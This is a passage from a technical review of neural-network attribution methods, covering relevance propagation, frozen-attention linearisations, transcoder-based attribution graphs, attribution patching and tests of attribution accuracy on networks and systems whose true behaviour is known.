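CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out on SST, and slightly better on IMDB. You et al. attribute the difference on SST largely to the softmax rule, which CP-LRP skips. Skipping it helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rules could be more useful in the earlier ones. They suggest treating a whole attention block as one operation, but have not developed a rule for doing so.

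Leave-one-out is a questionable standard here, because its removal score on IMDB was less than half that of either LRP method. This is probably because long reviews repeat the same judgement in several places, so removing any single word changes little, even when removing all the words that express it would change the prediction. If so, CP-LRP's higher correlation on SST shows that it better predicts the effect of removing one token, but no method consistently has the best removal score.

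*Revisiting LRP* (2025) proposes that transformer rules should also assign relevance to a token's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software records, so users don't have to write rules for each new architecture. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens in models that process both images and text. This method depends on the softmax and product rules that You and colleagues criticise. Their tests used BERT and a small digit classifier, so they do not show how much the errors matter in multimodal models.

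## Freezing the nonlinear parts of a transformer

CP-LRP treats attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants while it passes relevance backwards. Every nonlinear part of a transformer can be fixed in the same way, at its values for one prompt. The model then only adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices, so its output is a linear function of the input.

Attention weights and divisors are easy to freeze because each already multiplies or divides a vector. Activation functions need one more step. Many recent models use functions such as Swish, which multiplies its input z by a gate σ(z), where σ is the logistic function. Freezing Swish means recording σ(z) and treating it as a constant multiplier.

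### Equivalent linear mappings

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) did this for two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. It computes the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, while treating the frozen quantities as constants. The result, called the detached Jacobian, contains one matrix for each token in the prompt. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the products reproduces the model's output vector, with an error whose standard deviation is about a millionth of the output's. The same calculation with the ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output.

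Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) contrasts these models with bias-free ReLU networks, where the ordinary Jacobian already reproduces the output throughout a linear region. With Swish activations or softmax attention, the equivalent matrix changes with each input, so it is exact only at the input for which it was computed.

Arcadia Science used bias-free ReLU networks to study genes. In simulated data, averaging the Jacobian over the test cases recovered the true additive effects of gene variants. Averaging it over all combinations of a pair of variants recovered their interactions. The average over test cases would fail for a variant whose effect reverses direction, as x1's does in the running example, |x1| + 0.5·x2. Arcadia Science says the constraints do not reduce performance, although Hesse and colleagues found a small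 loss of accuracy in image classifiers without biases.

### How frozen coefficients differ from slopes

For a ReLU, the frozen gate equals the slope, so freezing it gives the ordinary gradient. For Swish, the gate and the slope differ. At z = −2, the gate is 0.119 but the slope is −0.091. Raising z to −1.9 lowers the output from −0.238 to −0.247, whereas with the gate frozen the output would rise.

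If Swish replaces the ReLUs in the running network, the network computes x1·tanh(x1/2) + 0.5·x2, a smoothed version of the same function. Both methods give x2 a coefficient of 0.5 everywhere, but they disagree about x1:

| x1 | Frozen coefficient for x1 | True slope for x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.18 |

At x1 = 1, x2 ranks first by frozen coefficient, but x1 ranks first by slope. Raising x1 from 1 to 1.1 increases the output by 0.088, close to what the slope predicts and almost twice what the frozen coefficient predicts.

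Multiplying the frozen coefficient of 0.46 by x1 = 1 gives x1's exact contribution relative to zero. This is because the frozen gate is the unit's output divided by z, which is DeepLIFT's multiplier for a baseline of z = 0. In this network, frozen coefficients therefore measure contributions relative to zero rather than sensitivities.

Freezing normalisation and attention also makes the linear version respond differently from the real model when the input changes. Normalising the vector (3, 4) divides it by its length, 5, and gives (0.6, 0.8). If the vector doubles, the real result is still (0.6, 0.8), but with the divisor frozen at 5 it becomes (1.2, 1.6). With frozen attention, changing a word changes the content it passes to other positions, but not how much attention it receives. The error of one part in a million doesn't measure these differences, since many sets of coefficients can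 give the same output at one input.

### Transcoders and the local replacement model

A single matrix from input to output also leaves out the intermediate steps. To recover them, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic divided the computation into small parts that people can label (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). They studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model.

A transformer keeps a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Each attention step and each MLP reads from this vector and adds its output to it. The individual units of an MLP are poor parts to label because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, a substitute that predicts an MLP's output from its input using a large number of features, few of which are active at once. In its simplest form, a transcoder computes

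feature activations = relu(E·x + b)

MLP output ≈ D·(feature activations) + c

Each row of E is a feature's encoder, which determines what the feature responds to. The matching column of D is the feature's decoder, the vector it writes to the residual stream. Training penalises prediction error, as well as the number and strength of active features.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and has a separate decoder for the MLP in that layer and in every later layer. Their activation function also sets a feature to zero when its value is below a threshold. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

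Putting the transcoder in place of every MLP gives a full replacement model. Its errors compound from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study:

1. Replace each MLP with transcoder features.
2. Add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output on this prompt. This error term is a constant vector.
3. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values on this prompt.

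The local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder missed. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' activation functions. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds the same kind of model for the image generator FLUX.1, which suggests that the construction is not specific to language.

### The score on an edge

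The local replacement model makes it possible to say how much one feature contributes to another. Let feature s have activation a_s and decoder d_s, and let a later feature t have encoder e_t. Feature s adds the vector a_s·d_s to the residual stream. Because attention and normalisation are frozen, a fixed matrix J carries this vector to the place where t reads. Feature t multiplies what arrives by its encoder, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The contribution of s to t is therefore

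edge score = a_s × (e_tᵀ · J · d_s)

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for per-layer transcoders. For cross-layer features, one sums the result over the decoders that write before t reads.

J is a sum over all routes from s to t through residual connections and attention heads. Each attention step multiplies the vector by the attention weight and by the matrix that the head applies to the content it moves. J excludes routes through other MLPs because the features that replace those MLPs have their own edges.

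Suppose feature A is active on an earlier word and feature B on the current one. A has an activation of 3 and a decoder vector of (1, 2), and B has an encoder vector of (2, −1). An attention head at B's position gives the earlier word a weight of 0.5, and its matrix swaps the vector's two entries. Normalisation then divides the result by 2.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Decoder of A | (1, 2) |
| Apply the head's matrix | (2, 1) |
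| Multiply by the attention weight, 0.5 | (1, 0.5) |
| Divide by 2 | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Multiply by B's encoder and add up | 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Multiply by A's activation, 3 | 2.25 |

If the word embeddings add 0.5 to B and an error term subtracts 0.25, B's input before its activation function is 2.25 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 2.5. The incoming edges always add up to a feature's input, apart from any constant biases, so completeness holds at every feature, not only at the output.

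According to the score, doubling A's activation adds another 2.25 to B. In the real model, doubling A could also increase the attention weight on the earlier word. If that weight rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and the divisor stayed the same, A's contribution would rise to 7.2 instead of 4.5. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore describes these direct effects as exact only for the given attention patterns and normalisation divisors.

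### Adding up the paths

The features, word embeddings, error terms and possible outputs form the nodes of an attribution graph. To find how much a node matters to the output over all paths, Ameisen and colleagues discard the signs of the edges and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. They then multiply the edges along each path and sum over paths. If the matrix N holds the rescaled edges, the sum is

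N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

They use this influence score to prune the graph. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and gives up about 20% of the behaviour explained. In one example, a pruned graph of 55 nodes had a completeness score of 0.70, while a less pruned version with 236 nodes scored 0.87. (This completeness score differs from the completeness of attributions. It measures how little of the graph's input comes from error terms.)

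As in Garson's algorithm, discarding signs means that paths that cancel each other out still add to a feature's influence. Influence is reasonable for choosing which nodes to examine but unreliable for determining the direction of their effects.

### Weights that hold across prompts

An edge score applies to only one prompt, because activations and attention patterns change with the input. But when a feature's output reaches a later feature directly through the residual stream, its contribution is its activation times a fixed number, the inner product of the earlier feature's decoder and the later feature's encoder. (For cross-layer features, one first sums the decoders between the two layers.) Ameisen and colleagues call this number a virtual weight. In principle, it could describe how two features interact on every prompt, except for interactions through attention.

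Most virtual weights were hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. In a plane, for example, any two of three evenly spaced unit vectors have an inner product of −0.5. A feature that writes along one of these directions changes the value read along the other two, even if the concepts are unrelated. If two features are never active together, a large weight between them has no effect on real text.

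Ameisen and colleagues looked for such unused weights by running about 150 million tokens through the research model. A substantial share of even the largest positive weights (the top one in a million) connected features that never fired together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because some of those pairs might fire together on other text. Olden's product has a similar weakness, since it counts paths that are never active on the data.

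Their correction multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features fire together:

corrected weight = virtual weight × average(a_s·a_t) / average(a_t)

The correction changes a weight of 5 between features that never fire together to 0, and a weight of 0.5 to 1 if the source always has an activation of 2 when the target is active. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the corrected weights gave a more sensible list of connections than the raw weights did.

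The correction also makes the weights depend on the data again, perhaps too strongly. Ameisen and colleagues found that some extremely small virtual weights received large corrected values because the features they connect often fire together. The opposite error occurs when one feature reliably switches another off. The two never fire together, so the correction removes a connection that matters.

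Restricting the set of features worked better in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues took the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most virtual weights among them made sense given the numbers those features respond to. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for "a number ending in 5".

### What frozen attention hides

An attribution graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output. This is true but unhelpful, because it omits the interesting step, in which an attention head attends to a word that previously followed "Aunt". Earlier work had found this step in small transformers.

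The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War has the same problem. It traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to the correct option, but it does not show how Haiku selected 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues describe graphs for such prompts as essentially useless.

To explain the attention itself, one has to attribute the score that determines each attention weight. For a position with residual vector x looking at a position with vector y, this score is xᵀMy, where M is a matrix built from the head's query and key weights. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

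attention score = the sum, over all features i at x and j at y, of a_i·a_j·(d_iᵀ·M·d_j)

In the example, one important pair might be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for each head and pair of positions. Several heads may also share one behaviour, in which case studying them separately is misleading.

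*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through such feature interactions and adds the results to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of feature pairs in another way, by splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable components. It attributes high attention scores to features that align within a component.

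Pairwise scores don't fully explain the attention weights. Softmax normalizes the scores across each row, so adding 1 to every score in a row leaves its weights unchanged. A pair that contributes strongly to one score therefore affects the weights only if the other scores in the row don't rise by a similar amount.

Freezing attention remains common because it is much simpler. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for cross-layer transcoders, still freezes attention and lists attention attribution as an important next step. Yang and colleagues, who study a model that processes images and text, use attention rollout to locate the image regions behind a feature. Their image maps therefore omit the content that attention moves, and their graphs don't show why it moves.

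### Suppressed features and error terms

By default, the graph shows only active features, so it leaves out features that affect the output by being suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known people suppress "can't answer" features in Haiku. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +4 from the form of a question and −6 from a feature for a famous name. Its total is −2, so it is inactive and has no node. Removing the famous name would activate it, and Haiku might then decline to answer.

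Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and including features active on either prompt. Mazur and colleagues point out that one can also decompose a feature's input before its activation function, and that this is informative even when the feature is off. In the example, the decomposition would show both the +4 and the −6, but using it requires knowing which of millions of inactive features to examine.

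Error terms hide computation more completely. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Haiku refused, but the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

A graph can also be misleading even when its error terms are small, because a cross-layer feature may replace several steps in the original model. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features that passed the concept upwards. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But it also omits an interaction that the single-layer version showed, in which Copenhagen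 and Denmark features reinforced each other.

### Five measures of agreement

"How well does the replacement match the model?" has several answers, which are easy to confuse. The figures here are for the 18-layer research model:

| Measure | What it records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | How far the transcoder's outputs are from the MLPs' outputs | about 11.5% |
| Full replacement model | How often the most likely next token stays the same, without error terms and with attention running normally | 50% of test prompts |
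| Local replacement model | Whether the output matches, with error terms | always, by construction |
| Completeness score | Share of the input to influential nodes that doesn't come from error terms | 0.80 on one prompt |
| Replacement score | Share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the words of the prompt | 0.61 on the same prompt |

The 50% figure applies to fairly difficult prompts, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

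The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because losses multiply along a path. If every node in a chain of three gets 80% of its input from known sources, the completeness score is 0.80, but only 0.8³ = 51% of the influence traces back to the start. On the prompt in the table, single-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.78, almost the same as the cross-layer transcoder's, but a replacement score of only 0.37. On the Copenhagen prompt, their average path was 3.7 steps long, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer version. Raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, and raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, so path length could account for nearly all of the difference in replacement scores.

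Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, show that the two scores can change by very different amounts. They edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and kept using a transcoder trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while the median completeness score fell by about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts.

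A loss concentrated at one step would produce this pattern. In a chain of five steps, if the step nearest the input goes from no error to 30% error, the replacement score falls by 0.3 and the average over the steps by 0.06. Friedman and Song interpret the gap as error terms absorbing what the transcoder can no longer represent. They trained the transcoder further on the edited model, using general encyclopaedia text, but this did not restore the score. The text may have contained little about the edited fact.

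The local replacement model would still have matched the edited model's output exactly, because its error terms are recomputed for each prompt, so checking only the output would not have revealed the problem. The result also matters for models that change after a transcoder is trained on them, for example through fine-tuning, although Friedman and Song tested only small factual edits.

### Good reconstruction without good replacement

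Transcoders are trained mainly to reduce reconstruction error, which is only a proxy for other measures such as the replacement and completeness scores. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. With the usual objective, they report scores of around 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active MLP neurons for each token and corrected the output with a trained linear map. These sparsified MLPs reconstructed the original MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did. However, replacing the original MLPs with sparsified ones changed the model's next-token probabilities less than replacing them with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore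 has little effect on the model's behaviour.

The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly on KL divergence itself. Without that map, the sparsified neurons did badly on both measures. Their result also doesn't hold for the replacement score of attribution graphs. With 10 to 100 active features per token, Gemma Scope transcoders, a public set for Google's Gemma models, scored higher than the neurons, though another kind of transcoder did not.

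Shabalin and Piotrowski's most important finding for attribution is that the agreement between the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs came mostly from features that closely match a single neuron. In the later layers, these neuron-like features accounted for over half of all feature activations. The other features varied more between training runs.

In an attribution graph, the edges into and out of a transcoder feature are together used in place of the slopes of the MLP that the feature replaced. A transcoder can match the MLP's outputs over a dataset and still have the wrong slopes, just as a fitted line can. A graph built from such a transcoder would add up correctly on the prompt but wrongly predict the effects of a change.

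### Intervention tests

Researchers can test such a graph by changing a feature in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues did this for Haiku's graph of the sum 36 + 59, which had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92.

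They also ran broader tests on the research model:

- Over 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph and measured the change in the model's output. Influence predicted these changes better than direct edges did, and both did better than the size of the activation.
- They compared the influence of one feature on another with the effect of switching off the first. The rank correlation was 0.72.
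- They made the same change to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew substantially over further layers, especially in size.

A correlation of 0.72 makes the graph a useful source of hypotheses. It does not show whether the graph gets the direction of an effect right, because influence has no sign and Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the absolute size of the effect. Attention patterns in the original model also stayed frozen during these tests, so the tests could not detect errors caused by freezing them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects are almost guaranteed to match under these conditions, so the real test is whether an effect passes correctly from one feature to a second and then to a third.

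Hanna and Ameisen tested such indirect effects in Qwen 3 models. The 14-billion-parameter model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", and features for "accountant" are already active at that point. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random active features did not help. The effects were much weaker when they froze all other features, so the "accountant" features act largely through intermediate ones, as the graph indicates.

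Which features count as important also depends on the output being explained. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built one graph for the next token and another for a toxicity score that a linear classifier computes from the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing the features found only in the next-token graph changed that token every time but lowered the toxicity score only to 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the features found only in the truthfulness graph left the truthfulness score almost unchanged.

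Yang and colleagues intervened on a model whose MLPs they had already replaced with transcoders. The success of these interventions is evidence that the graph describes that substitute model, but weaker evidence that it describes the original.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching avoids both transcoders and frozen attention. It approximates activation patching, in which one runs a model on two prompts, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and measures the change in the output. Activation patching is accurate but needs a new run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates the result from the ordinary slope:

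estimated effect = (value in the second run − value in the first run) × slope of the output in the first run

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of swapping each activation separately. Unlike an edge score, the slope includes effects through attention and normalisation, but only to first order.

In the running network, suppose the first run uses (2, 1) and the second uses (−2, 1):

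| Swapped quantity | Change | Slope in the first run | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −4 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| z of h1 | −4 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| z of h2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| output of h1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| output of h2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The estimates for the hidden units' outputs are exact because everything after them is linear. The others are wrong because a ReLU switches between the two values. Averaging the slope over points between the two values, as Integrated Gradients does, corrects all three but takes several more passes. Ameisen and colleagues note that some later work on the method has aimed to improve the gradient approximation.

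Attention can produce even larger errors. If a head gives two words scores of 10 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.99995, and the slope of that weight with respect to its score is only 0.000045. Changing the score from 10 to −10 moves almost all the attention to the other word, but the change in weight estimated from the slope is only −0.0009. Recomputing the softmax exactly with the new score, and using slopes only for the steps after it, avoids this error.

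Estimates are also unreliable when an activation affects the output through two routes that nearly cancel. If the true effects are 5 and −4.9, the total is 0.1. Underestimating the second effect by 10% gives a total of 0.59, almost six times too large. Errors in the other direction can make an important activation appear to have no effect. Blocking the gradient through one layer at a time helps to reveal such cases, because the remaining route is no longer cancelled. The method is meant for quick searches, so researchers usually check the activations with the largest estimates by running activation patching on them. This identifies false positives, but not important activations whose estimates were too small.

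## Testing attributions where the right answer is known

In the running example, the network |x1| + 0.5·x2, a biased linear fit and Olden's weight product both gave 0 for x1 and 1.0 for x2, for unrelated reasons. The true slopes are ±1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, but someone who didn't know the function might take the agreement as confirmation. Disagreement between methods is an equally unreliable sign of error, since two methods with different baselines can both be right.

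An attribution map can look plausible without being correct. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a test called the pointing game, which checks whether the highest scores fall inside a box that people have drawn around an object. This measures agreement with people, so it can penalise a map that correctly shows a network relying on the background.

### Deleting or replacing inputs

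The deletion test replaces inputs one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and records how fast the output falls. The insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the inputs in the same order. Both tests need only the network, and they check the order of the scores but not their sizes.

The result of a deletion test depends on the replacement values. At (2, 1), the running network's output is 2.5. With zeros as replacements, deleting x1 first lowers the output to 0.5, while deleting x2 first lowers it only to 2, so the attribution (2, 0.5) scores higher than (0, 1.0). If the replacement for x1 is −2 instead, deleting x1 doesn't change the output, and (0, 1.0) scores higher. Both results are right for the replacement values used, so a deletion score means little unless the test and the attribution share a baseline.

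Replacement can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the network has never seen such an input, and not because the deleted part mattered. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect with an image classifier whose weights they set by hand, so that it counts pixels of certain colours. In one version they added channels that respond erratically to unfamiliar colours. They ranked eight attribution methods with each test and correlated the result with the ranking by true accuracy:

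| Test | With erratic channels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-N works like faithfulness correlation, with groups of N random pixels. All three tests did worse when the network reacted to unfamiliar colours. The exact figures are uncertain because each correlation compares rankings of only eight methods. The rankings in the paper's appendix also give lower values for the erratic version (−0.36, −0.19 and 0.02) than those reported.

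### Retraining without the inputs

Training a new network on the altered data avoids unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe a test by Hooker and colleagues (2019) that removes a share of each image according to its attributions, retrains the network from scratch and measures the accuracy. If the removed pixels were important, accuracy should fall.

But this test examines the new network, which may use different inputs from the old one. It measures how important an input is to the task rather than to a particular network, as does refitting a linear model without that input.

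Removing the highlighted area can also reveal an image's class. If a method highlights a round area in images of balls and a square one in images of boxes, blanking those areas leaves a round or square hole. The new network can classify the images by the hole's shape, and its high accuracy would make a good attribution look bad.

### Simulated data and hand-built networks

Researchers can also compare attributions with the equation used to simulate the data, as in the tests of connection weights, but this works only if the network has learned that equation.

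Zhang and colleagues show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee this. They trained a classifier on two images, one per class. Each contained a large object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and both objects differed between the classes. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when shown only the edge objects. When shown only the central objects, it got one of the two right, no better than guessing. An attribution that ignored the central object would be faithful, but it would count as wrong when compared with the designed features. Such a shortcut is unsurprising with only two training images, and more varied data would make it less likely.

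When we set a network's weights by hand, as in the small network used as a running example in this report, we know what it computes. But a hand-built network may lack the redundancy and irregularity of a trained one.

### AttributionLab's colour counter

The main network in AttributionLab identifies the most common foreground colour in an image. Each image has four patches of different colours on a nearly black background. The network detects each colour, counts its pixels and converts the counts into class probabilities. Pixels of the most common colour contribute positively to the answer, pixels of the other three colours contribute negatively, and background pixels have no effect.

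Colour detection uses ReLUs to recognise whole numbers. The expression

relu(relu(x − i) − relu(x − i − 1))

is 1 if the whole number x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. To recognise 5, the network subtracts the result for "greater than 5" from the result for "greater than 4". This leaves 1 for x = 5 and 0 for every other whole number. A pixel has the right colour if its red, green and blue values all match.

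Zhang and colleagues scored each attribution by precision (the share of the attribution that lies on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully it covers them). They combined the two into an F1 score between 0 and 1, and counted a method as failing if it scored below 0.5.

| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | black baseline | fails |
| Integrated Gradients | true background as baseline | passes |
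| Occlusion (covers one small area at a time) | black covering | fails |
| Occlusion | true background as covering | passes |
| LIME | Felzenszwalb segmentation | fails |
| LIME | Quickshift segmentation | passes, but not at 0.6 |
| LIME | SAM segmentation | passes, also at 0.6 |
| DeepSHAP (based on DeepLIFT) | signs ignored | passes |
| DeepSHAP | positive or negative pixels alone | fails |

The background has a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour, so a black baseline looks almost the same. The network nevertheless treats black as an unfamiliar colour, and its output becomes erratic. Integrated Gradients then explains the difference between the output for the image and this erratic output, and its attributions may be correct for that difference but not useful. DeepSHAP also used a black baseline, so the same effect might explain some of its wrong signs.

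LIME's results depend on how well the segments match the coloured patches, because every pixel in a segment receives the same score. Relevance propagation found the pixels of the winning colour but missed those that counted against it. It did better on a simpler network that counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30, where it, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients all had nearly perfect precision and recall with black as the true background.

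The study did not test plain gradients. They would be hard to interpret on these networks, because a matching colour value lies exactly at a detector's peak, where the slope is undefined.

A single failure proves that a method isn't faithful for every network, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is. All relevant pixels in this test also matter equally, so it shows whether a method finds the right pixels and their signs, but is a poor check of whether the method can rank inputs by importance.

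### Why methods disagree on simulated data

Koenen and Wright (2024) varied the importance of the inputs in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. Their simulated target is a sum of separate effects:

Y = β0 + β1·g(x1) + … + βp·g(xp) + noise

The function g is linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, and the inputs are independent. The true contribution of input j is βj·g(xj), up to a constant that depends on the baseline. The experiment used 200 trained networks for each setting. For each input, the attributions were correlated with the true contributions over 1,000 test cases. Adding a constant to all of an input's attributions doesn't change this correlation, so most differences in baseline don't affect it.

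A separate test used 20 inputs, only ten of which affected the target. For each case, the measure was how many of those ten were among the ten inputs with the largest attributions.

| Method | Match with linear contributions | Match with nonlinear contributions | Finding the ten relevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | near zero | near zero | nearly perfect for linear effects, good for others |
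| Gradient times input, basic relevance rule | good | moderate and unstable | weak for nonlinear effects |
| αβ-rule | moderate | poor | not a focus of the test |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, average input as baseline | good | good | weaker than the Shapley-based methods |
| Shapley-based methods such as DeepSHAP | good | good | good, and best for nonlinear effects with much data |

The gradient's poor match with the known contributions is not a fault, because the gradient measures sensitivity. If an input's effect is linear, the correct slope is the same in every case. Any variation in the gradient therefore comes from imperfect training, and the correlation between that variation and the contribution is close to arbitrary.

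The same property helps when using the gradient to identify relevant inputs. An input with a linear effect has a nonzero slope even when it is at its baseline and contributes nothing, while an irrelevant input has a slope near zero everywhere.

Differences in baseline explain much of the disagreement between rankings. Suppose the target is x1 + x2, where x1 averages 0 and x2 averages 2. At (1, 2.1), a zero baseline gives scores of 1 and 2.1, so x2 ranks first. With the averages as the baseline, the scores are 1 and 0.1, so x1 ranks first. Across many cases, the two sets of scores for x2 are perfectly correlated because they always differ by 2. When every input was rescaled to an average of zero before training, the two baselines were the same and most methods agreed.

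Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. This conclusion is convincing for additive functions of independent inputs, but they didn't test interactions, where methods can divide credit differently even with the same baseline.

They also compare attributions with the equation, not with the network. For inputs with four categories, the networks explained only 55% to 60% of the variance in the target. If all coefficients were 1, which is consistent with the results for linear effects, a perfect model would have explained about 87%, with noise accounting for the rest. A mismatch between an attribution and the equation could therefore be due to the network's poor fit.

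### The Lorenz-63 system

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, an August 2026 preprint, used a physical system with strong interactions. The Lorenz-63 equations are a simplified model of a heated fluid:

- dx/dt = 10·(y − x)
- dy/dt = x·(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = x·y − (8/3)·z

The system is chaotic. Its state circles within one of two lobes and switches between them at irregular times. Near the middle, a tiny change in the state can determine which lobe comes next. A ReLU network with three hidden layers learned to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead, with an R² of 0.9999.

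Because the equations are known, one can calculate the true slopes, which measure how the future state responds to a small change in the present one. Higgs and colleagues built three references from these slopes. They compared the network's gradient with the slopes directly. They compared gradient times input and relevance propagation with the slopes multiplied by the state. For Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, they averaged the slopes along a path from the average state and multiplied the result by the distance.

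Each method agreed best with its own reference. At 500 states, the attribution methods matched the sign of their own reference in 90% to 100% of comparisons (leaving out the smallest values) and the sign of the other attribution reference in 65% to 76%. The gap was wider for the sizes of the scores, which correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with the other. These correlations exclude relevance propagation with the z⁺-rule, whose signed scores correlated at 0.68 with gradient times input, compared with 0.95 for two other relevance rules.

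Part of this grouping follows from the design, because each reference uses the same formula as the methods it matches. The result still shows that comparing a sound method with the wrong reference can make it look bad.

The attributions agreed least with the physics in the stable lobes, where the network's forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong slopes. Their measure of agreement may also contribute, because it compares the proportions of the scores. The true slopes are small in the lobes, so the same absolute error distorts the proportions more.

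The plain gradient is by definition the network's own slope, so any mismatch must come from the network. The study therefore tests whether the network learned the physics at least as much as it tests the attribution methods. As with the linearity score, good predictions are weak evidence that the slopes are right.

Neither this study nor Koenen and Wright's tested LIME, and none of the three studies tested connection-weight products. The main evidence on these products from tests with known answers is still the simulations from 2004 and 2015, whose results conflict.

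### Suppressor variables

An attribution can describe a network perfectly and still mislead someone trying to learn about the data. Suppose a shop weighs each jar of jam when it is empty and again when it is full. If the jar's empty weight is unrelated to the amount of jam, it gives no information about that amount on its own. It is still a suppressor variable, because anyone calculating the amount of jam from the full weight has to subtract it.

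Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use the same structure. The target z is 1 or −1, the first input is x1 = z + noise, and the second is x2 = noise. If the noise is also 1 or −1, there are four equally likely cases:

| Target | Noise | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
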